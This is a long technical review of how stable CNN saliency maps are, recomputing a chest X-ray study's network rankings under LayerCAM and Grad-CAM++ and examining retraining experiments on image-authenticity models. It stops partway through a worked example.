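InceptionV3's IoU falls most on COVID-19 images, where DenseNet201's barely changes (0.825 to 0.818). In the paper's example X-ray, InceptionV3's IoU drops from 0.949 to 0.071, far more than the class average. Because COVID-19 has a low weight, it accounts for only about a fifth of the overall fall. Tuberculosis accounts for a third, although its own IoU falls by much less.

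Between the two checkpoints, the centre of the COVID-19 maps moved by an average of 21% of the image's diagonal under Grad-CAM++ and 10% under LayerCAM. The maps' entropy fell by 0.635 bits under Grad-CAM++ but hardly changed under LayerCAM. The more concentrated maps probably had smaller masks, and the IoU can fall even if the new mask lies entirely inside the old one. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from the highlighted area shrinking. The correlation between the maps was actually a little higher under Grad-CAM++ (0.339 against 0.267).

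### Stability as a property of the pair

Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and the attribution method together. If so, we can't say whether InceptionV3 is more stable than DenseNet201 without naming the method. One genuine reversal is enough to refute the claim that the method never affects the ranking, but it doesn't show how often rankings reverse. The study covered only two methods, both gradient-based, on three convolutional networks.

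They compare an unqualified claim of stability to a claim of statistical significance that doesn't name the test. Suppose six patients improve on a treatment by 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 20 points. A sign test, which counts only how many improved, gives a p-value of 0.03, and most researchers would call the result significant. A t-test, which compares the average improvement with its spread, gives about 0.25, because the one large value greatly increases the spread. Both calculations are correct, so "the improvement was significant" is ambiguous unless we know which test the researchers ran.

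Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) make a similar comparison in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, but reach a less comfortable conclusion. They treat explanations, including Grad-CAM and its variants, as statistics of functions, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers as the mean does for a dataset. A p-value has a clear interpretation, even if people often get it wrong. It is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Attribution methods are supposed to identify which features were important, but their answers differ so much that they can't all be formalising the same concept.

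This weakens the analogy. Readers can look up what a t-test is used to determine, but after looking up the formula for LayerCAM they may still not know what it means for one location to score twice as high as another. Naming the method is useful because it makes a stability claim reproducible, but it is not enough to make the claim meaningful.

Bordt and colleagues also discuss what agreement between formal definitions can prove. In the 1930s, several definitions of what a machine can compute turned out to be equivalent, which was a strong reason to think they had captured the intuitive idea. Agreement between attribution methods might support a stability claim in the same way, but less strongly when the methods have a lot in common. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, for example, could agree just because they start from the same activations and gradients.

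### Objections

Some researchers already test whether explanations survive noise in the input, but Elangovan and Ting say these tests usually use only one attribution method. They argue that if a model's maps withstand noise but its stability score depends on the choice of method, the model has the same kind of fragility that the tests are meant to detect. This is only partly convincing, because noise changes the input, whereas a new attribution method changes the measuring instrument. Two methods can give different results for a stable model, just as two thermometers can give different readings of a steady temperature.

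Another objection is that changes in the maps don't matter as long as the predictions stay accurate. Because the filter kept only predictions that were already correct at epoch 8, the paper attributes the drift to a reorganisation of the network's internal features, not to the correction of errors. It adds that maps which highlight different anatomy for the same disease would undermine doctors' trust. But the drift could also be a move to better evidence. The study has no radiologists' annotations to test this, and the paper acknowledges that it measures consistency, not clinical correctness.

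The most serious objection is that attribution methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. The paper largely accepts this and argues that it supports its case, because if each method measures something different, no single method can justify a general claim. That answers researchers who make general claims from one method, but it fits less well with the paper's recommendation of DenseNet201, which is based on the network's similar scores under both methods. If the methods measure different things, similar scores are no more an advantage than having the same number for one's height in centimetres and weight in pounds. The recommendation makes sense only if both methods are imperfect measures of the same quality.

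The paper also describes a hospital that picks InceptionV3 for its high LayerCAM score and then shows its radiologists Grad-CAM++ maps. It claims that the explanations have then become less stable, even though the model hasn't changed. The radiologists might well see different maps, but the study doesn't measure that difference. Its scores compare the finished network with an earlier version that had a frozen backbone, and the hospital would never use that version. Finding out what the radiologists would notice would require comparing the two methods' maps at epoch 19.

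### Why DenseNet201 might be different

Elangovan and Ting suggest that the three networks' designs explain the three patterns. Dense connections might let the evidence change coherently during fine-tuning, because each layer can draw on everything computed earlier. They propose that InceptionV3's parallel pathways produce stable activations, which LayerCAM reflects. They think the same pathways also produce volatile gradients across different filter sizes, which affect Grad-CAM++. They suspect that ResNet50V2's shortcuts disturb higher-order gradients.

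The paper calls these explanations hypothesis-generating, but the captions of its example maps are much firmer. One caption states that shortcuts "fundamentally destabilize" the flow of gradients and that this rules the network out wherever explanations are critical. The experiment can't establish that, because it has only one network of each design and the three also differ in depth and map resolution. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, InceptionV3's last grid is only 5 by 5, while the other two have 7 by 7. Coarser maps tend to overlap more, which might help explain InceptionV3's high LayerCAM score. And if the Grad-CAM++ code used the usual simplified formula for the coefficient α, it never computed a higher-order gradient.

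DenseNet201's maps came from the output of the last dense block, which contains the channels of all 32 layers in the block as well as the block's input. If fine-tuning changes the earlier channels less than the later ones, the earlier channels would keep the map stable under either method. However, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) explains that the dense connections stop at the end of each block because the feature maps then change size, and a transition layer passes the information on.

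InceptionV3 is harder to fit into the paper's explanation. In its standard form, the layer used for the maps feeds directly into an average that weights all locations equally, so the gradient is the same everywhere within a channel. LayerCAM's separate weights for each location then reduce to one weight per channel, as in Grad-CAM++, and the two methods differ only in the coefficient α. Here the denominator of α is 2 plus the channel's own contribution to the class score, which should be tiny because 2,048 channels share the score. So α should be close to 1/2 for every channel, and the two methods should produce almost identical maps and stability scores, but the reported scores are 0.777 and 0.643.

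The other two networks normally have a further normalisation and a ReLU before the average, so their gradients can vary by location. The choice of method should therefore matter least for InceptionV3, yet its score fell by 17%. The only modification the paper mentions is a new output layer, which wouldn't change this argument. The drop may come from how negative gradients were handled. The paper's description of LayerCAM includes a ReLU but doesn't specify whether it is applied to the gradients before the channels are summed. If one method kept negative gradients and the other dropped them, that would explain the difference between InceptionV3's two scores, and the parallel pathways might have nothing to do with it. Comparing the maps from a single checkpoint would settle this, since the two methods should match almost exactly once both drop negative gradients.

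Testing the broader hypothesis about architecture requires more networks. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* lists four versions of DenseNet for ImageNet, with 121, 169, 201 and 264 layers. If dense connections keep the scores similar across methods, the other three versions should show the same pattern, and the pattern should weaken in a copy with some of those connections removed.

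## Recomputing the chest X-ray ranking from its published tables

InceptionV3 has the higher average score under LayerCAM, by 0.078, but DenseNet201 leads by 0.047 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting also published the results for each class, so anyone can average the classes differently and check whether the ranking still reverses. The figures below are recalculated from the paper's tables of headline scores, significance tests, variation between methods and results by class, and do not appear in the paper itself.

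As a check, multiplying the class means by the published weights should reproduce the headline scores. For InceptionV3 under LayerCAM, the sum is

0.235 × 0.806 + 0.087 × 0.774 + 0.528 × 0.775 + 0.089 × 0.720 + 0.062 × 0.767 = 0.778

The published score is 0.777, and the small difference comes from rounding. The other five IoUs also match to within 0.001.

### Where InceptionV3's lead comes from

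The next table subtracts DenseNet201's IoU from InceptionV3's in each class, then multiplies the gap by the class weight. A positive number favours InceptionV3.

| Class | Weight | Gap, LayerCAM | Weighted | Gap, Grad-CAM++ | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | −0.027 | −0.006 | −0.194 | −0.046 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | +0.063 | +0.005 | −0.071 | −0.006 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | +0.158 | +0.083 | +0.073 | +0.039 |
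| COVID-19 | 0.089 | −0.105 | −0.009 | −0.414 | −0.037 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | +0.072 | +0.004 | +0.034 | +0.002 |
| Total | | | +0.078 | | −0.048 |

Under LayerCAM, tuberculosis contributes 0.083, which is more than the whole lead. The other four classes together slightly favour DenseNet201.

Each tuberculosis image counts for more within its class because the class is small, and the class also gets a higher weight. Before filtering, one tuberculosis image therefore counts (1,202/141)² ≈ 73 times as much as one lung opacity image.

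InceptionV3's advantage on tuberculosis would probably hold on a different sample of test X-rays. The published significance tests imply that the difference between the two networks' IoUs has a standard deviation of about 0.19 across images. If 100 tuberculosis images passed the filter, the standard error of the mean difference would be about 0.019, far smaller than the gap of 0.158. But this result is specific to tuberculosis, although the headline score is presented as a result for chest X-rays in general.

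DenseNet201 is more stable than InceptionV3 on normal and COVID-19 images under both methods, and InceptionV3 is more stable on tuberculosis and lung opacity under both. Pneumonia is the only class where the more stable network depends on the method, and it accounts for only 0.012 of the total swing of 0.126. The ranking by average reverses mainly because InceptionV3's advantage on tuberculosis halves and its deficits on normal and COVID-19 images grow.

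### Three ways to average the classes

With equal class weights, the top two models by IoU still swap places. InceptionV3 leads DenseNet201 by 0.768 to 0.736 under LayerCAM but trails it by 0.609 to 0.723 under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 stays last under both methods, with 0.544 and 0.388 respectively.

Another option is to count every image equally. The paper doesn't give the number of images in each class after filtering, so the calculation has to use the class sizes in the full test set. With this weighting, InceptionV3 leads by 0.020 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 leads by 0.125 under Grad-CAM++. The published significance tests, which use the filtered images, give 0.019 and 0.127, so the approximation seems good enough.

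The same three weightings can be applied to Pearson correlation and centre-of-mass displacement. Higher correlation means more stability, and so does lower displacement.

| Measure | Weighting | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 / DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 / DenseNet201 | More stable under each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Published | 0.777 / 0.699 | 0.643 / 0.690 | InceptionV3, then DenseNet201 |
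| IoU | Equal classes | 0.768 / 0.736 | 0.609 / 0.723 | InceptionV3, then DenseNet201 |
| IoU | Equal images | 0.761 / 0.741 | 0.603 / 0.728 | InceptionV3, then DenseNet201 |
| Correlation | Published | 0.220 / 0.368 | 0.386 / 0.345 | DenseNet201, then InceptionV3 |
| Correlation | Equal classes | 0.252 / 0.420 | 0.406 / 0.398 | DenseNet201, then InceptionV3 |
| Correlation | Equal images | 0.297 / 0.462 | 0.432 / 0.444 | DenseNet201 both times |
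| Displacement | Published | 0.090 / 0.096 | 0.136 / 0.100 | InceptionV3, then DenseNet201 |
| Displacement | Equal classes | 0.089 / 0.084 | 0.143 / 0.089 | DenseNet201 both times |
| Displacement | Equal images | 0.089 / 0.083 | 0.146 / 0.088 | DenseNet201 both times |

The reversal in IoU survives every weighting. The reversal in displacement exists only with the published weights, because it depends on tuberculosis.

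Elangovan and Ting report an effect size of d = 0.10 for InceptionV3's LayerCAM lead when every image counts equally. Here d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and their scale treats anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also report p < 0.001, which is compatible with a negligible effect because the sample is large. The test statistic is d multiplied by the square root of the number of images, or 0.10 × √2,430 ≈ 4.9, and anything above about 3.3 gives p < 0.001. These tests support the equal-weight lead of 0.019, not the weighted lead of 0.078 in the headline results.

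### Correlation puts ResNet50V2 first

Ranking the three networks by correlation instead of IoU reverses their order under both methods. With the published weights, the LayerCAM correlations are 0.403 for ResNet50V2, 0.368 for DenseNet201 and 0.220 for InceptionV3. Under Grad-CAM++ they are 0.506 for ResNet50V2, 0.386 for InceptionV3 and 0.345 for DenseNet201.

By correlation, the network that Elangovan and Ting call universally unstable is the most stable of the three. InceptionV3's correlation rises when the method changes from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++, although its IoU falls by 17%. The paper uses IoU as its primary measure and does not mention that correlation gives the opposite order.

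*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) finds that the choice of metric can also change the ranking of a different kind of saliency model, which predicts where people will look in an image. Several metrics rank these models similarly, but others, which are extremely sensitive to regions that a model misses, give a different order.

Wide masks, like those in the ten-cell example, could explain why InceptionV3 has both the highest IoU and the lowest correlation. Two unrelated masks that each covered 87% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.777 by chance. *Boundary IoU* (2021) shows a related bias in image segmentation, where growing or shrinking a mask by a fixed number of pixels lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one.

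The spread of InceptionV3's correlations is a further reason to suspect wide masks. Under LayerCAM, they have a mean of 0.220 and a standard deviation of 0.465. If every correlation were between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.220 × 0.780) = 0.414 with that mean. So despite an average IoU of 0.777, the correlation must have been negative on some images, meaning that locations above the map's average at one checkpoint tended to be below it at the other.

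ResNet50V2 may have the opposite problem. Its Grad-CAM++ maps gained 0.516 bits of entropy during fine-tuning, equivalent to spreading the score over about 2^0.516 ≈ 1.43 times as much area. If the masks grew by the same factor, the IoU could not exceed 1/1.43 ≈ 0.70, even if each new mask contained the old one. The actual IoU was 0.383, so growth of this size would explain only part of the low score.

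The paper does not report mask areas, so neither explanation is certain. The average mask area for each network, method and checkpoint would be enough to test both.

### How much depends on the network and how much on the method

The six headline IoUs also allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation comes from the network. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, give the formulas for a two-way split of this kind, which they use on models that make predictions from tables of data. Applied to the X-ray study, the split treats each score as a sum of four parts:

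score = overall mean + architecture effect + method effect + interaction

The architecture effect is a network's average across both methods minus the overall mean. The method effect is a method's average across the three networks minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the overall mean and both effects.

The overall mean is 0.6185. LayerCAM's average is 0.0465 above it and Grad-CAM++'s is 0.0465 below it. InceptionV3 averages 0.710 and DenseNet201 averages 0.6945. Without an interaction, changing the method would move both networks by the same amount:

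| | LayerCAM without interaction | Published | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.7565 | 0.777 | +0.0205 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.7410 | 0.699 | −0.0420 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.4975 | 0.519 | +0.0215 |

Under Grad-CAM++, the interactions have the same sizes and opposite signs. Without them, InceptionV3 would lead DenseNet201 by 0.0155 under both methods. A ranking can reverse only if there is some interaction, but a small one is enough when two networks have such similar averages.

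Squaring each effect and adding the squares over all six scores gives 0.0844 for architecture, 0.0130 for method and 0.0053 for interaction. Dividing each sum by their total, 0.1027, gives the shares in the first row below.

| Scores included | Architecture | Method | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, published weights | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Three networks, equal class weights | 76% | 17% | 7% |
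| Without ResNet50V2, published weights | 3% | 55% | 42% |

The narrower part of the thesis still holds, since the order of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 does depend on the method. The results fit less well with the claim that stability is "not an intrinsic model trait", because most of the variation among the six scores is between networks, and ResNet50V2 has the lowest IoU under both methods.

The 82% is high largely because ResNet50V2 scored so much lower than the other networks. It drops to 3% when ResNet50V2 is left out, so it does not describe networks in general. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the shares depended on which models they compared. The model and interaction shares grew when they added five older methods to their regression comparison.

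There is also no way to tell how much of the 5% is a real interaction, because each combination of network and method has only one score from one training run. Any chance effect of training that affected the two methods differently is counted as part of the interaction. Zhao and colleagues were able to check whether their interactions reappeared when they split the data differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which splits the variance of interpretability scores for language models, gives a confidence interval for every share. Even in this much larger study, one share of 57% has an interval from 38% to 80%.

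### Figures that conflict

Some of the paper's figures differ because they use different weights. InceptionV3's IoU falls by 17.3% with the published weights and by 21.2% when every image counts equally. For the same reason, its LayerCAM lead over DenseNet201 is 11.2% in the main text and 2.6% in the appendix. In the hospital example, Elangovan and Ting quote the weighted scores, 0.777 and 0.643, but give the fall between them as 21.2%.

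Weighting doesn't explain the two effect sizes reported for InceptionV3's fall, d = 1.47 in the main text and 0.73 in two appendix tables. Dividing the weighted fall of 0.134 by the pooled standard deviation of the two headline scores gives 0.88, which matches neither. The better figure is probably 0.73, because it appears with the details of the test. It would make the effect medium on the paper's own scale, although the paper calls it large.

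A few descriptions also conflict with the data:

- A caption credits InceptionV3 with the highest LayerCAM IoU in four of the five classes. The table below it shows three: pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung opacity.
- The main text describes ResNet50V2's entropy change of −0.516 as extreme concentration. By the paper's own formula, a negative change means that the maps became more spread out.
- DenseNet201's F1 score after fine-tuning is 0.935 in one table and 0.941 in another, where 0.935 is its score before fine-tuning. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.)
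- The example maps carry the labels epoch 9 and epoch 18, but the study compares epochs 8 and 19.

None of this changes the order of the networks by IoU. The mistake about entropy matters most, because Elangovan and Ting use the supposed concentration as evidence of how ResNet50V2's shortcuts behave.

### One training run of each network

Elangovan and Ting trained each network once, so their p-values account for variation between X-rays but not between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, the error from sampling 1,000 test questions was about 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generators, where retraining changed a common quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same generator. Adding test images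 would reduce only the sampling error, not the variation between training runs.

Those scores measure performance, but explanations also vary between runs. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that networks with identical architectures could produce different explanations when the random seed or the order of the training data changed. Arun and colleagues compared retrained copies on chest X-rays, including copies of InceptionV3, one of the three networks here.

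Modest variation between training runs would put the reversal in doubt. If retraining changed a network's average IoU with a standard deviation of 0.02, the gap between two networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.028. DenseNet201's lead of 0.047 under Grad-CAM++ would then be only 1.7 standard deviations from zero, and InceptionV3's unweighted lead of 0.019 under LayerCAM would be less than one.

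### Limits of the data and the measurement

All the X-rays come from one dataset, which the paper doesn't name, and rankings of networks can change between datasets. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a DenseNet was better than a ResNet at detecting collapsed lungs on the dataset used for training, but worse on X-rays from another dataset. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps focused on the upper right lung field in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections and all eight of its confident false alarms, which suggests that it had learned to rely on that region. This comparison concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show how often stability rankings change, but relying on one region could also make a network's maps appear stable.

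The study also uses a single threshold, and the choice of threshold can affect the ranking. *SVD-Fusion CAM* scores attribution methods by how well their maps match an object's location at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For small objects, its own method is best at the first two but falls behind LayerCAM and HiResCAM at 0.7. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) avoids choosing one threshold by measuring the area under the IoU curve across 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The same area could be measured for the two checkpoints.

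In their segmentation experiments, Draelos and Carin instead pick the threshold that gives each method its highest IoU against a human outline of the object. That would not work for measuring stability, because there is no correct outline when comparing two maps, and a threshold low enough to include almost the whole image would make nearly any pair look stable.

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are also similar methods, since both rely on positive gradients. This arguably makes a reversal between them more striking than one between very different methods. But it also weakens the case for DenseNet201, because a difference of 0.009 between two similar methods is little evidence of how the model would perform with LIME or occlusion.

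Finally, the networks were not equally good at epoch 8, when their backbones were still frozen. InceptionV3 had an F1 score of 0.767, compared with 0.911 for ResNet50V2 and 0.935 for DenseNet201. By epoch 19, InceptionV3 had gained 0.198 and DenseNet201 only 0.006. DenseNet201's maps may therefore have stayed similar because the network had less left to learn, rather than because of its dense connections. However, InceptionV3 improved most and still had the highest LayerCAM IoU, so low scores at epoch 8 don't always go with unstable maps. Comparing two checkpoints from late in fine-tuning, when all three networks had similar accuracy, would remove most of this difference.

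## Image authenticity: ten retrainings of six networks

Elangovan and Ting trained each network only once, but Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten copies of each of six networks. The six networks predict how authentic an image looks to people, and the aim was to find out whether saliency maps could reveal which details people rely on. Using the maps this way would be hard to defend if retraining a network changed its maps, or if equally good networks highlighted different parts of the image.

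### Ratings, backbones and heads

The images come from AIGCIQA2023, a public collection of 2,400 images from six AI image generators. Twenty-five people gave each image one rating for how authentic it looked and another for its quality. Re Depaolini and Hasson left out 1,033 images whose prompts asked for something unrealistic, such as an illustration, and used the other 1,367. The networks learned to predict each image's average authenticity rating.

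Those averages are noisy because people disagree. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.50. An average over all 25 raters is more reliable, and the standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula) puts its reliability at 2 × 0.50/(1 + 0.50) = 0.67. The square root of this, 0.82, is roughly the highest correlation with the average ratings that a perfect model could reach.

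VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3 were trained on labelled photographs. The sixth backbone, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet50 trained without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. All six backbones stayed frozen. In each copy, training adjusted only a new head of 0.5 to 1.2 million parameters, which turns the backbone's output into an authenticity score. Each copy had only about 950 training images, too few to train the backbone as well, according to the study.

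DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins predicted the ratings best, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. The other four reached between 0.50 and 0.56.

### Comparing the maps

The maps come from Grad-CAM, LIME and multiscale pixel masking, a form of occlusion. Pixel masking covers a square around every pixel in turn, using squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, each map takes about 150,000 runs of the network, so Re Depaolini and Hasson applied pixel masking to only one copy of each network when they compared architectures.

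The within-architecture comparison measures stability. Ten copies of a network give ten maps of the same image, or 45 pairs of maps. The image's score is the average IoU over these pairs, and the network's score is the average of the image scores over 138 test images.

The across-architecture comparison measures agreement between networks. For Grad-CAM and LIME, it averages the ten maps from each network and correlates the averages of two networks. Averaging removes much of the variation between copies, so the remaining differences should come mainly from the architectures. Pixel masking compares single copies, so variation between copies still affects its results.

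Before making the maps, Re Depaolini and Hasson took the unusual step of pruning each copy. They removed channels one at a time from the layer that Grad-CAM uses, for as long as this reduced the error on the test images. The maps therefore come from somewhat different networks than the ones whose accuracy is given above. For Barlow Twins, pruning raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.62 to 0.80, but the higher figure isn't a fair measure of accuracy because the test ratings guided the pruning.

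### VGG16 falls from first to fifth

This table shows the mean IoU between retrained copies, using the top 5% of each map:

| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.81 (1st) | 0.43 (5th) | −0.38 |
| VGG19 | 0.77 (2nd, tied) | 0.44 (4th) | −0.33 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.77 (2nd, tied) | 0.52 (1st, tied) | −0.25 |
| ResNet152 | 0.77 (2nd, tied) | 0.52 (1st, tied) | −0.25 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.46 (5th) | 0.39 (6th) | −0.07 |
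| DenseNet161 | 0.41 (6th) | 0.47 (3rd) | +0.06 |

Every score is far above the chance overlap of 0.026, so the copies have a lot in common. But when the method changes, VGG16 drops from first to fifth and DenseNet161 rises from last to third.

Re Depaolini and Hasson stress that the two methods converge, and describe the LIME results as showing the same pattern, with slightly lower stability for DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3. This is true of EfficientNetB3, but DenseNet161's LIME maps are more stable than those of both VGG networks. The Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores is only 0.03. That estimate is very rough with six networks, but it provides no evidence that the methods rank networks alike.

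The reversal between VGG16 and DenseNet161 doesn't depend on the threshold, since it also appears at the top 15% and the top 25%. It is weaker with Pearson correlation, where VGG16 leads by 0.99 to 0.78 under Grad-CAM but the two networks tie at 0.85 under LIME.

Scores also vary widely from image to image, most of all for DenseNet161 under Grad-CAM. Under LIME, the standard deviations are between 0.11 and 0.14 for all six networks. DenseNet161's LIME lead of 0.04 over VGG16 is smaller than this, but because the scores are averaged over 138 images, the lead has a standard error of only about 0.014 if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The lead would therefore probably reappear with new images, though the gap of 0.01 between the VGG networks might not.

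LIME's own errors may account for some of its lower scores. The simple model that LIME fits to each image explained only 44% to 60% of the variation in the network's predictions, depending on the network. But the fit was best for VGG16, so a poor fit can't explain why VGG16 fell so far. Running LIME twice on the same copy would show how much of the difference between maps comes from its random sampling.

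A more technical cause of DenseNet161's low Grad-CAM score may be that its maps cover only about 2% of the channels its head receives. The maps come from the final dense block's last single layer, which produces 48 channels in the standard design, while the head receives all 2,208 channels from the end of the block. Pruning removed an average of 41% of those 48. Different heads could use the few that remain in different ways and still make similar predictions. LIME would avoid this problem because it tests the whole network. Computing Grad-CAM at the end of the block would be a simple check, though it wouldn't help with EfficientNetB3, whose maps already cover every channel its head receives.

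DenseNet161 had the smallest change between methods, as DenseNet201 did in the chest X-ray study, but both of DenseNet161's scores are below 0.5. Similar scores under two methods can mean that a network's maps are about equally unstable under both.

### Stable maps of image quality

The ratings of authenticity and quality correlate at 0.84, so a network can predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality alone. VGG16's predictions correlate at 0.61 with the quality ratings. If quality were their only link to authenticity, they would correlate with the authenticity ratings at about 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.51. The actual correlation is 0.54. For Barlow Twins, the same calculation gives 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.50, but the actual correlation is 0.62.

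Re Depaolini and Hasson test this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third can predict. With A for the authenticity ratings, P for the predictions and Q for the quality ratings, the formula is

r(A, P | Q) = [r(A, P) − r(A, Q) · r(P, Q)] / √[(1 − r(A, Q)²)(1 − r(P, Q)²)]

The average partial correlation was 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19, and neither value differed significantly from zero. It was 0.24 for Barlow Twins, 0.20 for EfficientNetB3, 0.16 for DenseNet161 and 0.15 for ResNet152.

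So the network with the most stable Grad-CAM maps had apparently learned nothing about authenticity except what authenticity has in common with quality. Its maps might consistently mark the sharp or well-lit areas of an image, and the IoU would not reveal this. However, the partial correlations come from the networks before pruning. Pruning raised VGG16's correlation with the authenticity ratings from 0.54 to 0.63, so the copies that produced the maps may have depended a little less on quality.

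Across networks, better predictions did not mean more stable maps either. DenseNet161's predictions had the highest correlation with the ratings, but its Grad-CAM maps were the least stable. The predictions of its ten copies also agreed more closely than those of VGG16's copies (0.90 against 0.84), though its maps overlapped about half as much.

Re Depaolini and Hasson found no significant correlation, within any network, between the stability of an image's Grad-CAM maps and the size of the prediction error. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.10. With 138 images, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be significant, so the test could have missed a weak link. Such a link would be of little practical use for flagging bad predictions, since a correlation of −0.14 accounts for only 2% of the variation in error.

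Images that people rated as more authentic tended to have more stable maps, with correlations of up to 0.31 for Barlow Twins and 0.29 for EfficientNetB3. There was no such relationship for the VGG networks.

### Weak agreement between architectures

Maps from different architectures were much less similar than maps from retrainings of the same architecture. Under Grad-CAM, the averaged maps of DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3, ResNet152 and Barlow Twins tended to have moderate positive correlations with each other, while the maps of the VGG networks differed from all four. Under LIME, the correlations were low for most pairs. Under pixel masking, they were near zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19.

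The near-zero results may be partly due to the method, because pixel masking produces unsmoothed maps, which tend to match less closely. Using single copies adds more noise. But on some images, the pixel-masking maps of different networks correlated above 0.5, so the method can detect agreement.

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network's success at predicting people's judgments is weak evidence that its maps show what people looked at. One architecture might highlight the right cues, or each might highlight some of them, but we can't determine which from the maps alone.

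### The Rashomon effect

The study relates its results to the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well in different ways. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001 and, according to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), used it even then to show that good models can give different importance to the same input features.

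Suppose every sick patient in a dataset has a shadow in both lungs and no healthy patient has a shadow in either. One model could check only the left lung, another only the right, and a third could average the two. All three would be perfectly accurate, and the data would give no reason to prefer one, but a correct saliency map would look different for each.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use a formal definition. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose loss L is within a tolerance ε of the best:

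R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here L* is the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type achieves. If the loss is the error rate, the best model is 93% accurate, and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that is at least 92% accurate. Nobody can list all of these for a neural network, so researchers train many copies and keep the ones that are accurate enough.

By this standard, the six architectures in the authenticity study are an imperfect example. Their typical prediction errors ranged from 7.1 to 9.9 points on the 100-point scale, so some of the disagreement between their maps may arise because the weaker networks learned less. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins are more closely matched, with errors of 7.5 and 7.1. The ten retrained copies of a single network fit the definition best.

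Most retraining experiments vary several sources of chance at once. In this one, the division of the images changed along with the seed. Apicella and colleagues also separated these sources, training 100 copies under each condition and varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On tables of data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between explanations most. On two sets of small images, the three sources differed much less in their effect. Accepting only the most accurate copies hardly changed the overlap on the image sets.

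### Earlier retraining experiments

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose each input is a single number x, and the label is positive when x is above 0. The function x has the right sign everywhere, and its gradient is always 1. A second function equals 2 + sin(5x) for positive x and −2 + sin(5x) for negative x, with a steep slope joining the two parts at 0. It also has the right sign everywhere, but its gradient away from the join is 5·cos(5x), which swings between −5 and 5. A method that used gradients to measure importance would give very different results for the two functions.

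The proof requires the two networks to give the same labels, but not the same scores. If their scores matched for every possible image, their gradients with respect to the pixels would match too. The proof also shows only that pairs with matching labels and different gradients exist, not that ordinary training would produce them.

Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. In one experiment they changed only the random seed, and in another they left out a single training example. On German Credit, a set of 800 loan applicants, two networks with different seeds shared on average about 1.4 of their five most important features for the same applicant. When one applicant was left out instead, the networks still shared only about 2.5 of the five.

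Their image results also compare maps of different images, which is a stricter baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, maps of the same picture from networks with different seeds had a structural similarity of 0.25. Maps of different pictures from the same network scored 0.50, so these maps depended more on which network produced them than on what was in the picture. Images of bowel tissue gave the opposite result, with 0.82 for the same image in different networks and 0.18 for different images in the same network. Retraining therefore has no single typical effect, even when the attribution method stays the same.

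In *Agree to Disagree*, Matthew Watson and colleagues tested copies with identical architectures by training a simple classifier to identify which of two copies an explanation came from. The consistency score is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. For DenseNet-121 networks that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the score was 0.33, which corresponds to identifying the right copy about 83% of the time. For support vector machines on handwritten digits, it was 0.94.

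This measure is much stricter than IoU. If one copy always gave a single corner pixel a slightly higher score, the classifier could separate the two copies perfectly, even if the rest of their maps were identical. The high score for support vector machines is also unsurprising, because their training problem has essentially one best solution, so the seed has little effect. A neural network can finish training with many different sets of weights that give almost the same loss.

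### What a frozen backbone hides

Because the backbones in the authenticity study were frozen, Grad-CAM adds up the same channels for all ten copies of a network, and only the weights can differ. Suppose there are two channels, with activations of 4, 1 and 0 at three locations for the first and 5, 1 and 1 for the second. One head gives them weights of 1 and 0.2, and another gives them weights of 0.2 and 1:

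| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head, weighted sum | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Second head, weighted sum | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

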